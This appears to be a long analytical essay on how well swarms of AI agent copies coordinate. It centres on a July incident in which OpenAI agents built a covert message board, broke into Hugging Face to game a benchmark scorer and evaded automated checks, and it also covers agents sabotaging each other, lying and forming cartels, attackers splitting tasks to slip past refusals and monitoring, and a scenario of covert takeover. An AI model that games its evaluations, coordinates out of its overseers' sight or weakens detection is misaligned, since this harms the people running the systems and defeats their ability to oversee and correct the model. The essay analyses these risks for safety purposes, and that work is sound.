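At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including all eleven that the AI analysts had rated as the most important coordinators of the break-in. The agents had not talked about many of them running out of budget at once, so Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. Activity fell sharply, and on July 13 Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

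The group outlasted its leaders. Another coordinator was active on July 13, the agents introduced signatures that morning, and a later set of agents found the board and adopted the signatures too. The rules and notes remained available on the board after the contexts of the agents that wrote them were gone. This suggests that a group of copies can survive the loss of members if it keeps good shared records. But the survivors were less active and made less progress on the break-in, and nobody knows whether the full group would eventually have corrected its false belief or broken up.

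### Numbers, a common problem and training

The agents had a lot of help in coordinating from their circumstances and their training. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), which compares the incident with human behaviour online, describes it as coordination "assembled from nothing under pressure", which overstates how spontaneous it was.

The agents that organised themselves were a small and unusual part of those OpenAI launched. If it launched only 20,000, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them, and the true share could be much smaller. Some of the others may have solved their tasks without needing help, or failed to find other agents. With so many agents running, a few unusual ones were enough to start a board. The incident shows that copies can organise themselves under these conditions, but not how often they would do so elsewhere.

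The agents also had an unusually strong reason to cooperate. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that could not solve their own tasks all benefited from one general way to pass, so they had a common aim. Agents were also more likely to join when they had more room to reason, and therefore more time to explore.

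A third influence was training. According to OpenAI, the main research model had been trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. OpenAI also trains its leading models to delegate and exchange information through an official collaboration tool, which these tests did not provide. In rare cases during training, agents improvised channels. Some left notes in shared storage as a memory aid, and others found the notes and realised they were not alone. Training sometimes rewarded this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but the more serious cases rose sharply.

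In Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown similarly says that the company now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to reach goals together. The July group is therefore better evidence of what copies can do after training in teamwork than of what identical weights achieve without it. It is still relevant to future copies, since developers have strong reasons to continue this training.

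Later experiments have reproduced the first step. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) found that one line in a configuration file listing a shared message board was enough for agents to begin coordinating on it, and the difference from a control version was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0003). In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents contacted others much more often when their instructions stated that they had been trained to collaborate. The paper rightly calls this crude evidence about training, because telling a model it has been trained is different from training it. Both results concern how agents start to communicate, and provide little evidence about whether they would go on to create owners, vetoes and signatures.

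Agents outside this group have also improvised communication channels. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents shared answers during a web research task, and the investigators believe they were separate from the July group. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), an outside reconstruction of the wiki episode, counts three independent incident reports in which isolated agents used shared storage to communicate. In one, from the UK AI Security Institute, agents left each other instructions in a code repository.

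### The Cooperative AI Foundation's reading

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems, published its own analysis, Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, on the same day as the investigators' report. Anderson relied on what OpenAI had already disclosed, including a conference talk. He identifies the agents in the UK institute's case as copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5, so models from more than one company have behaved in this way. He thinks training subagents to follow an orchestrator may have made agents too ready to adopt a group's aims.

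Anderson worries mainly about correlated failure, in which something in the context misleads one agent and many similar agents follow. The rush to join the break-in and the false belief about scoring both fit this pattern. He cites agents that justified taking part by pointing to their peers' participation. The investigators' later figures suggest that imitation was only part of the reason, since nearly all the agents in their sample also aimed to learn about the scorer.

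He also expects groups that form without permission to have more ambitious goals than their members, because an agent with a larger goal needs more help. He considers the July evidence mixed, since the group stayed focused on its test. The investigators' figures fit that assessment. Of the 100 agents sampled, 66 showed a wider interest in gaining shared resources or access, but mainly as a means to the same end.

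The group's size may also have contributed less than its activity suggests. Anderson cites results from Anthropic in which coordinated groups of agents found about as many software security flaws as agents working separately with the same number of tokens. He argues that coordination would help more in a real attack, where agents can combine discoveries and act before defenders respond. That is plausible, and the July agents did build on each other's findings. But his argument is about what a group can do in a given time, and the incident provides no measure of how much each additional agent added.

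## Mathematical models of how coordination losses grow with numbers

Most experiments on agent teams use fewer than ten agents, and even the July group had only about 1,200. Karnofsky's argument involves several hundred million copies. Nobody can test a group of that size, so any conclusion about it depends on a model of how coordination losses change as a group grows. If coordination takes the same share of the work at every size, a huge population of copies remains very productive, but if that share grows with the group, extra copies may eventually add nothing.

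### A fixed tax

In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams with an orchestrator had an overhead of 285% for almost the same success rate as a single agent, so each unit of output required 3.85 times the resources. If this ratio held at every scale, 100 million copies in such teams would do as much work as about 26 million copies working without the overhead.

The ratio comes from very small teams, so it is only an illustration at this scale. It is also based on turns, and the same study's figures for successes per token would give about 32 million instead. The exact figure hardly matters, because even if coordination used up 99% of the work, 100 million copies would still do as much as a million with no coordination losses. If coordination uses up a fixed fraction of the work, an owner with enough computing power can make up for it by running more copies, so this kind of loss barely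 weakens an argument based on numbers.

### Losses that grow with the group

Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, sets out a model of growing losses that engineers use for computer systems. It gives the output of N processors as a multiple of one processor's output. Applied to agents, it is:

C(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

Here a stands for contention, the time agents spend waiting for something only one of them can use at a time, such as a locked file. b stands for the work of keeping all the agents consistent. In the discount job, only one pair of subagents could disagree about the units. A group of N agents has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so this work grows roughly with the square of N.

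The formula follows from adding up the time a job takes. Suppose one agent needs time T. A share a of the job has to happen one step at a time, so it takes aT however many agents there are. The rest shrinks to (1 − a)T/N when N agents divide it. Each agent also spends time bT on staying consistent with each of the N − 1 others. The total is:

T(N) = aT + (1 − a)T/N + b(N − 1)T

Dividing T by T(N) gives Gunther's formula. Gunther compares the last term to Brooks's law, the rule that adding human programmers to a late software project makes it later.

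Output peaks when N is √((1 − a)/b). With the illustrative values a = 0.02 and b = 0.0001, the peak is at about 99 agents, which together produce about 25 times one agent's output (99 / (1 + 1.96 + 0.97)).

| Number of agents | Fixed tax (N / 3.85) | a = 0.02, b = 0 | a = 0.02, b = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| 99 | 26 | 33 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 260 | 48 | 8.3 |
| 10,000 | 2,600 | 50 | 0.98 |
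| 100 million | 26 million | 50 | 0.0001 |

With ten agents, the group with growing losses produces far more than the one that loses a fixed share of its output. With 99 they produce about the same, and with 10,000 the group in the last column produces less than one agent would alone. We can therefore infer very little about millions of agents from a test on a handful unless the test also shows how the losses change with size. In practice, a group past its peak could keep its output at about 25 by leaving the extra agents idle.

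When b is zero, Gunther's formula becomes Amdahl's law, an older rule in which output never falls as copies are added but cannot exceed 1/a. For 100 million copies to match the output of 26 million under the fixed tax, a could be no larger than about 0.00000003, which means that almost nothing in the job could require the whole group to wait.

Better communication would not remove this ceiling. Patel expects copies to exchange internal states directly, and Kim and colleagues agree that such a channel might change how teams scale. If it made b a hundred times smaller, the peak would move from 99 agents to 990, but peak output would rise only from about 25 to 45, because a = 0.02 still caps output at 50.

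Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size, while Gustafson's law applies to a job that grows with the group but whose indivisible part stays the same. Gustafson's law gives an output of a + (1 − a)N, so with a = 0.02, 100 million copies would do the work of 98 million. Copies that each serve a different customer are close to Gustafson's case, and copies that all edit one program are closer to Amdahl's. Gunther warns that such nearly proportional growth has been difficult to achieve in practice.

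He calls his formula the universal scalability law. According to *A Methodology for Optimizing Multithreaded System Scalability on Multi-cores* (2011), it is "universal" because it applies to both hardware and software and needs only two parameters. The name is not evidence that the formula fits language model agents.

### The ceiling that Cursor got past

In Cursor's first design, where agents shared one locked file, twenty agents did the work of two or three. If they did the work of three and b was zero, then 3 = 20 / (1 + 19a), so a was about 0.30. On those assumptions, adding more agents could never have raised the output above the work of about 3.4 agents.

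One measurement cannot determine both parameters, though. If the whole loss had come from keeping agents consistent, b would have been about 0.015 and eight agents would have done the work of more than four, so Cursor could have sped up the project by removing twelve agents. Lin reports that the agents spent most of their time waiting, which fits contention much better. But he does not explain how he measured their output, and his later range of one to three agents would make the ceiling even lower.

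Gunther's formula also assumes the worst kind of queue, in which all the agents request the lock at once. If their requests had been spread out, twenty agents would have almost reached a ceiling of about three. The estimate is similar under either assumption.

Cursor's redesigned system clearly passed this limit. Lin reports a peak of about 1,000 commits (saved changes) per hour, which 3.4 agents could match only if each saved a change about every 12 seconds. Commits measure activity rather than useful work, but the gap is too large for this to explain it. Better models don't explain it either, because they would still have had to wait for the lock. The value of *a* therefore came from how Cursor had organised the work, not from the copies.

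After the redesign, the disk became the new bottleneck because hundreds of agents were compiling code on one machine. A later version of the project split the program into many self-contained parts, so the agents waited far less for the compiler and the system ran several times faster.

Lin describes the final design as giving "linear scaling of token throughput". Tokens mainly measure what the agents consume, so this does not establish that useful output grew in proportion. A Cursor engineer told Willison that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, while Lin writes that most runs peaked at several hundred. Even proportional growth at that scale would be weak evidence about millions of agents. If a were 0.0001, 300 agents would do the work of 291, a loss too small to notice, but no number of agents could do the work of more than 10,000.

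### Measured growth in small teams

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of reasoning turns that a system of n agents takes per task:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

They extrapolate to a total of about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. If ten agents shared those turns equally and worked in parallel, each would take about 16, more than twice the 7.2 that one agent needs for the entire task. The team would be slower than one agent and use more turns in total.

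The formula is a weak basis for predictions about large groups. Kim and colleagues fitted it to averages for different layouts, and the teams in their main comparison had only three or four agents. Teams of three took more than twice as many turns when they debated as when they worked independently, so layout mattered at least as much as size. They also conclude that in teams of more than three or four, each agent has too little capacity left to reason. This holds when a fixed budget is divided among more agents, but an extra copy usually comes with its own computing power. In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents did best with seven members.

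How fast token use grows also depends on what the agents have to read. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had one to eight copies of a model speak in turn, each reading everything said so far. Token use grew with the square of the team's size, because each new agent adds text and reads everyone else's. By contrast, *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested systems of one to seven agents that passed on summaries, and token use grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

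Both papers report that performance peaked at a middle group size, but the evidence for a decline is weak in at least one case. With Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, accuracy on abstract algebra rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four and fell to 65% with eight. Li, Gu and colleagues asked only 17 questions per subject, three times each, so the fall is four answers out of 51.

Software can reduce the overhead of keeping agents consistent without changing the agents. *Token Coherence* (2026) adapts a method that computer processors use to keep their copies of data up to date. When someone changes a shared document, the system marks each agent's copy as out of date, and an agent fetches the new version only when it needs it. This replaces repeatedly sending every document to every agent. In simulations it cut the overhead by 84% to 95%, so b also depends on the system's design.

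### Agent teams as distributed computers

Engineers have studied the limits of distributed systems, in which computers work together by exchanging messages, for decades. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested whether Amdahl's law also applies to agents. They gave twenty small programming tasks to teams of one to five copies. In one version, 18 of the tasks were independent, and in another, 16 depended on each other. Based on their estimate of how much of the work could run in parallel, five agents could be at most 3.6 times as fast as one in the first version and 1.2 times as fast in the second.

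Teams were faster on the more independent tasks, as the law predicts. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the median team was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When the agents chose their own tasks, it was only 0.88 times as fast. These agents overwrote each other's files and started tasks before the work they depended on was ready. Their token costs rose with team size without any gain in speed.

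Assigning tasks in advance made a team wait for its slowest member, and larger teams waited longer. Mieczkowski and colleagues leave Gunther's law to future work, and nobody seems to have published reliable values of a and b for teams of language model agents.

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, provide a more controlled test of whether contention belongs to the copies. They ran two agents on the same model at the same time, on ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, and changed only the rules for sharing:

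- With no coordination, the pair finished about 1.5 times as fast as two agents working one after the other, but only 13% of runs ended correctly.
- With locks, the pair was 1.04 times as fast.
- When an agent whose information had gone out of date had to start again, the pair ran at 0.93 times the speed of working in sequence.
- When the software told an agent what had changed and let it repair only the affected work, the pair was 1.4 times as fast, and about 95% of runs ended correctly.

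Databases hold a lock for milliseconds, but an agent may hold one for minutes while it reasons, and agents tend to read far more than they need. In Gunther's formula with b = 0, switching from locks to notifications lowers a from 0.92 to 0.43. Part of the remaining 0.43 arises because one task in a pair often took longer than the other.

In one of the pairs, two sound pieces of work combined badly. Agent A had to find and repair every service that was running a faulty version of some software. Agent B had to create a test copy of one of these services. A listed the services before the copy existed, and B read the original service's version number before A repaired it. Both reported success, but the new copy still had the faulty version. Lyu and colleagues argue that no stronger model would have acted differently, since each step was correct when the agent took it. This slightly overstates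 the case, because A's final check listed the new copy and A decided that it was outside the assignment. A more careful agent might have reported it.

### Smaller groups and layers of managers

Keeping all agents fully consistent is resource-intensive and may be impossible. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) cites a proof by Halpern and Moses that agents cannot attain common knowledge in an asynchronous system, where nothing guarantees when a message will arrive. Common knowledge means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The proof concerns messages and timing, so it also applies to agents with identical weights. A large group has to work without complete agreement, usually by limiting which agents need to agree with each other.

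Splitting the work into independent subtasks is the simplest way to do this. With the illustrative values a = 0.02 and b = 0.0001, 100 million copies in a single group would produce almost nothing. Divided into about a million separate groups of 99, they would do the work of 25 million, and in groups of ten, the work of 84 million. *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025) uses Gunther's formula similarly, to decide how to divide a swarm of robots among separate tasks.

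The drawback is that a discovery stays in the group that made it, and several groups may do the same work without knowing it. The totals are also meaningful only if the results are useful separately or fit together with little further effort. Somebody has to find a way to divide the job that makes this true, and many jobs can't be divided that way.

A hierarchy is more suitable when the parts do have to fit together. If every manager directs ten agents, 100 million workers need eight layers of managers, or about 11 million managers, which adds only 11% to the number of agents. Each manager exchanges messages with at most eleven others, whereas if every worker consulted every other, about five quadrillion pairs would have to communicate.

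The hierarchy delays information and loses some of it. A fact that a worker discovers passes through eight reports before it reaches the top, and through eight more messages before it reaches a worker in a distant branch. If each step preserved 95% of the important facts (again, only an illustration), 66% would reach the top and 44% would reach the other worker. Giving each manager a hundred agents would halve the number of layers, but every manager would have ten times as many reports to read.

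Sending too many decisions to the top also limits how much work a hierarchy can do. If a thousandth of the work had to wait for the root planner, the whole population could never do the work of more than 1,000 agents. Managers therefore need to make decisions without asking the root planner, which led Cursor's planners to design the same SQL component three times. Shared records of decisions reduced this duplication, but agents then had to write, read and reconcile them.

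Carlini's sixteen agents show how much these limits depend on the task. When they all got stuck on the same kernel bug, they were no more useful than one agent, which effectively raised a to 1 (with b = 0). Carlini's new test software lowered a again with the same model and number of copies.

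## What the failures do and do not show about copies facing human opposition

Two copies of a strong model often fail to fit two small features into one program. A reader could infer from this that even millions of copies would be unable to defeat people who were trying to stop them. Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Teams of copies lose much of what their members could do alone, even when no copy gains by holding back.
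2. These losses come from being separate copies, so better organisation would leave most of them in place.
3. The losses are at least as large as those in the human groups that would oppose the copies.
4. Defeating people takes work that such losses would spoil, and the opponents could make the losses worse.

A large population of copies would coordinate no better than its human opponents, so its numbers would help it much less than Karnofsky assumes.

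The first premise is true of some work, such as adding features to shared code, and false of other work, such as searching the web. The other three are less certain. Even if all four were true, copies could still win through greater skill or speed, so the argument concerns only one of their possible advantages.

### Failures among copies that want the same thing

The failures in the coding, maze and hidden-fact experiments are evidence against the idea that copies share knowledge and can predict each other, but not against the idea that they share goals, because no agent gained from its partner's failure. This limits what we can infer from them, because the fear behind the copy claim is largely that copies would side with each other against people, and a failed merge is not evidence either way about that.

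One objection is that the agents shared a goal only because the researchers gave them one. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents worked on the same code with slightly different instructions, such as which programming language to convert it to. The agents tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. Having identical weights did not give them a common purpose strong enough to override their instructions.

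But a group of copies that had set out to defeat people would already have a common aim, and Karnofsky assumes one. The experiment shows that such an aim has to come from instructions or training. Training can also remove rivalry. In Vending Bench Arena, where agents compete in business, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened its rivals. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced this behaviour to particular parts of the training, and it disappeared when the company left those parts out when training Claude Opus 4.8.

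The July incident offers a different kind of evidence, about loyalty. People who fight a human conspiracy can hope that a member will inform on it. Wijk and colleagues searched all their traces for agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating, and found between three and six, none of which did so. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part, but the investigators do not describe it as trying to stop the others.

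The agents may have kept quiet for reasons that had little to do with loyalty. Some saw no easy way to reach a person, and others thought reporting was not their task. Anderson adds that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have drawn mostly agents inclined to cheat. But the same selection would shape a future group, so its opponents could not count on informers.

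The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, doubts that the agents' written reasoning reveals their motives. He cites studies in which models gave plausible reasons unrelated to how they had reached their answers. He also cites research in which reminding a model that it is an AI made its output more like science fiction about AI. On this view, the July agents' talk of helping "the collective" could be an imitation of such fiction rather than evidence of a motive.

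This is a good reason to discount the quotations, but not the agents' actions. One agent agreed to try something that might crash its own environment, announced the test, and never reported back. Its trace ends just after the experiment. A commenter on Newport's post also points out that talk of beliefs can be useful if it predicts behaviour, since the agents probably would not have done most of what they did if they had not expected a strict scorer. To people opposing the copies, whether the copies do the work matters more than whether they sincerely want to help.

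Newport had also first explained the swarm, a large group of cooperating agents, as a way of managing prompts, with an orchestrator directing subagents. If the July incident had worked like that, it would have shown only that subagents follow instructions. In an update on September 1, 2026, he acknowledged that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent loops. He added that, according to other commentators, the model had been tuned towards cooperation, which might make the messages "somewhat expected". With that correction, the incident does show separate copies finding a common cause, though this may partly reflect their training.

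### Who would repair the organisation

The repairs described earlier undermine the second premise. Better procedures greatly improved results on the hidden-fact tasks and in Cursor's database project with the same model weights, so much of the loss came from how people had organised the copies.

However, people made those repairs, usually after watching the teams fail and with a test to measure success. A group of copies fighting people would have to make such repairs itself.

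The July agents managed some of this. Because submitting an answer ended an agent's run, some agents set up scripts that would send the board a message when the scorer opened their answer. Wijk and colleagues report that several early scripts raised false alarms because their makers accidentally triggered them. The first real signals showed only that something had read the file. The coordinator then put a series of agents in charge of the project and had them recruit volunteers. Early on July 11, one agent, helped by about half a dozen others, got its script to send back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

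Records also let later agents continue the work. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra, drawing on OpenAI's report, says that on July 19 agents running on a different model found the old board, built on its notes and completed a technical step that the first group had never managed. The later agents were not copies of the ones that wrote the notes, so this kind of cooperation did not require identical weights.

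The premise is therefore too strong as a general statement about copies, but it may hold for a group that has little time. The July agents learned by trial and error, and some trials ended an agent's run. After the agent that tested the crash disappeared, the others warned everyone not to repeat its experiment. The group lost one agent out of more than a thousand in learning this. In a conflict, a failed trial could also alert the opponents, and the group might not get another try.

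A more radical reply is that copies with a shared record are not really separate. The writer Venkatesh Rao suggests that if the whole swarm is treated as the unit, messages between agents start to resemble a single system's internal state. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger compares a swarm to a beehive that may be better viewed as having one mind. These descriptions fit the fact that findings lasted longer than the agents that made them, but they do not reduce the losses. If the July board was the memory of one mind, it was a poor memory, because many files were damaged and ideas spread slowly.

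### The bar is human coordination

The third premise compares copies with people, so evidence about copies alone cannot support it. Only the hidden-fact and coding experiments tested people on the same tasks. People did better than the agents in both, which supports the premise, but the results come from small groups and mostly from models that are no longer among the best.

Unlike a pair of programmers, the human side of a real conflict would include companies, police forces and governments that do not share all their information and sometimes want different things. Copies may not have conflicting goals.

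It also matters how the losses combine with numbers. Suppose each side has N members, each member can produce s alone, and the side loses a share f of that output to poor coordination. The strength of the copies relative to the people is then:

R = (N_copies / N_people) × (s_copies / s_people) × (1 − f_copies) / (1 − f_people)

If copies lose 70% of their output and people lose 40%, each copy keeps half as much as a person of equal skill (0.3 / 0.6). The copies would then need to outnumber the people two to one to break even, and with ten times as many members they would still be five times as strong. Slightly greater losses than people have would therefore not cancel a large advantage in numbers. They could if the losses grew with the size of the group, as they do in some of the mathematical models, or if the members' output could not simply be added together.

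The July incident also suggests that the humans coordinated poorly. By June 26, agents had gained control of OpenAI's internal software store and were leaving each other messages there. According to Wijk and colleagues, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on July 4, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI moved to a new copy of the store on July 6, which erased the messages, and approved new experiments on July 7. Anderson says that OpenAI cleared the message board without detecting it. Agents were exchanging messages again about 20 hours after the first agents in the investigators' dataset started running.

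The two companies involved also had different information, much as participants do in a hidden-profile task. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, and said so publicly on July 16. OpenAI had the traces of the agents responsible, but IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that OpenAI connected them to the break-in only after it detected unusual activity on July 19.

It would be unfair to judge people by this episode alone. Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately turned off monitoring for these tests, so for much of the time nobody was looking. The episode shows that organisations can overlook a group of agents. It does not show how well organisations would work together against a group they had noticed.

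Opponents have to understand a group as well as notice it. Greenblatt, who did most of the investigation's trace analysis, writes that his main takeaway is the lack of good ways to understand or oversee what swarms are doing and what they aim to do. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing to study less than a week of messages. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, the management writer Tom Davenport (2026) says he thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents and wants large swarms outlawed. His figure looks like a rough guess, but the investigators' experience supports his general point that large swarms are hard to keep track of.

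People would presumably turn to AI for help, as the investigators did. If copies coordinate easily, the defenders can have well-coordinated copies too, which weakens the copy claim independently of the evidence from failed teams. But the defenders may not be able to trust those copies. The investigators' analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies but could not rule them out. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family, since copies are likely to go wrong together. Defenders who follow this advice would give up little, because the evidence that copies work together better than different models is weak.

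### Work that divides and work that does not

Teams of language model agents have done well at searching, and at engineering with reliable tests. They have done badly when each step depended on the last, or when separate pieces had to fit together and nobody could test the whole. An attempt to overpower people would probably require both sorts of work. Copies could separately search thousands of computer systems for weaknesses, but acting everywhere at the right moment would be harder to divide among them.

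Suppose 20 groups of copies have to act within the same hour, and each succeeds 95% of the time. All 20 succeed only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If the plan needs only 15 of the 20, it works more than 99.9% of the time. So a modest error rate will usually defeat a plan that needs every group, but hardly matters if the plan has groups to spare. The second figure assumes that one group's mistake does not alert the opponents in time to stop the others.

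The break-in at Hugging Face combined sequential work with parallel search. According to Wijk and colleagues, one agent found working login credentials on the morning of July 10. About 19 hours later, the same agent found a flaw that exposed private files, and about 11 hours after that, another agent began running its own code on a server. The steps were sequential because each made the next possible, but many agents could search for each step, and one agent's success was enough for all of them.

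More agents can speed up a sequence of searches, up to a point. If one agent would need 1,000 hours on average to find each of three steps, N agents searching independently would need about 1,000/N hours per step. If passing on each discovery takes one more hour, a hundred agents need about 33 hours in total and a thousand need about six, but no number of agents can finish in less than three. The fourth premise is therefore wrong to the extent that it treats all sequenced work as unsuitable for large groups.

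Large numbers of agents also caused trouble in July. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra explains that after agents had opened a way into Hugging Face, they could have interfered with each other if too many used it at once. Coordinators used holds to prevent this, and she says the agents mostly obeyed.

The loss of context seen in benchmarks can even help an attacker. Anderson recounts how a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude for espionage, in a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers had Claude split the job into tasks that looked harmless, then gave these to other Claude agents. No subagent saw enough to recognise the purpose, so missing context, which ruined the result in the discount job, helped the hackers get past the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. But people had planned the campaign, so it does not show that copies could have designed and combined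 the parts themselves.

Public debate about such attacks has centred on the internet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Vishal Misra of Columbia University replies in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the internet has no central switch and runs on millions of routers from different makers, and that this diversity is a defence.

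Diversity does make the job bigger, since one flaw would not open every system. But many copies could work on thousands of different systems at once, so Misra's defence is weaker against a large population of capable copies than against a single program. John Thickstun of Cornell University raises a more damaging objection in the same CBS News article. AIs would need enormous computing power for such an attack, the advanced chips are scarce, and he thinks AIs would need human help to get many more. A shortage of chips would limit how many copies could run, however well they coordinated.

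Moshe Vardi of Rice University points out that an attack need not reach the whole internet to be a disaster. Even if the sceptics are right about a complete takeover, serious damage would still be possible and would require much less coordination.

### Opponents who interfere

People could cut the copies' communication channels, remove their coordinators and plant false messages. None of the team experiments described earlier included an opponent who tried any of this. The closest was Tran and Kiela's test with damaged text, but random damage is much easier to recognise than a false message written to be believed. The only other evidence is the July incident, in which some of these things happened, mostly by accident.

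Cutting a channel gained little time while the conditions that had produced it remained. When OpenAI replaced its software store on July 6, it unintentionally erased the earlier board, and the agents launched afterwards built a new one in about a day, apparently without knowing about the old one. But the agents did lose the notes on the erased board. The later agents also depended heavily on one part of the store, which OpenAI estimates carried at least 95% of the store's messages. Agents had used outside services as well, but only for a small share of their messages, and nobody knows whether the whole group could have moved there in time.

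The sudden stop on July 12, which ended the runs of all the leading coordinators of the break-in, is weak evidence about how well copies would cope if opponents removed their coordinators, because opposition probably did not cause it. Nobody seems to have chosen the coordinators as targets, watched how the others reacted, or gone after their successors. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop in activity partly to the break-in having turned up little of use, so the drop does not measure how much losing the coordinators affected the group. The stop does show how vulnerable copies are when someone else controls the computers they run on.

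Hugging Face's lockout on July 13 was real opposition. Wijk and colleagues quote the reasoning of three agents that lost access. One guessed that the service was overloaded or under maintenance, and another thought its credentials had expired. Both waited. The third reported to the board that a login no longer worked. Nothing in these passages suggests that the agents realised people had shut them out. Three examples from a group that had already shrunk cannot establish a pattern, but they are the only direct evidence of how these agents responded to human resistance.

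Part of the explanation may be that the agents were not trying to beat people. They often worked around automated security checks, though usually only the check that blocked their next step, and they rarely reasoned about avoiding human detection. A group that expected resistance might prepare for it, which would require its members to agree in advance on backup channels and successors. The July agents provide little evidence either way on whether copies could do that.

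The signatures that the July agents eventually adopted would have stopped an outsider from posing as an agent that had already published a key, but not from joining under a new name and posting a false discovery that looked plausible.

Shared weights could make such a lie more effective. Opponents who have the same model can try several false messages on their own copies and expect the most effective one to work on many of the copies they oppose. The predictability that is supposed to be an advantage of copies would then help their opponents. Nobody has tested this on a large group of copies.

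Copies are harder to deceive about claims they can test themselves. Another agent reproduced the flaw at Hugging Face before hundreds joined the attack, and agents soon dropped a false prediction about when environments would restart once the time had passed. The belief in a strict scorer lasted for days because no agent could easily test it. A careful opponent would therefore lie about things the copies could not verify, such as what the defenders knew or planned.

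Commentators disagree about how hard anyone resisted the agents in July. The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents and that alarmed commentators accepted the industry's story about their power. Alan Woodward, quoted in Scientific American, denies that the agents were running amok. If the restrictions were that weak, the agents' success is little evidence of how they would do against determined defenders. But 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* argues that the outcome depended partly on the target, that a similar attack on something less secure and more important could have done far more damage, and that developers have already trained much more capable systems. Both arguments can be right, since not every hospital or bank will be a determined defender.

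### Opponents who do not know

All this assumes that people know they have an opponent. Cotra, who has said that what happened in July may be the clearest warning shot there will ever be, is more worried about a group of agents that people do not notice. Speaking for herself and not for METR, she describes a sequence in which agents establish a covert group inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to find it. The company keeps supplying computing power and building better models, which join the group, and it hands over more and more of its work to them. In late August 2026, she thought the leading agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. She also thought the July events felt more than halfway from the incidents known six months earlier to a full takeover.

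The failures of agent teams have little bearing on this argument. Cotra's agents need to be willing to help each other and to keep records that successors can use, and there is evidence of both from July. The agents also have years of ordinary work in which to fix mistakes, during which nobody cuts off their communication. Her estimate of how far agents still have to go is much harder to assess, because it is a judgement about how their motives and abilities will change, which the team experiments do not measure.

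However, hiding is also a coordination problem, because any one agent can expose the group. If each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance per day of doing something that gives the group away, the chance that at least one does so on a given day is 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With ten agents it is 1%. A covert group therefore has to choose between size and secrecy, unless its members become extremely careful. The July agents were not this careful. Heavy traffic from agents caused the outage of July 4, and other activity set off OpenAI's alarm on July 19.

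But a mistake exposes a group only if somebody understands it. The outage led OpenAI to investigate, repair a security flaw and replace the store, but the company still did not find the messages.
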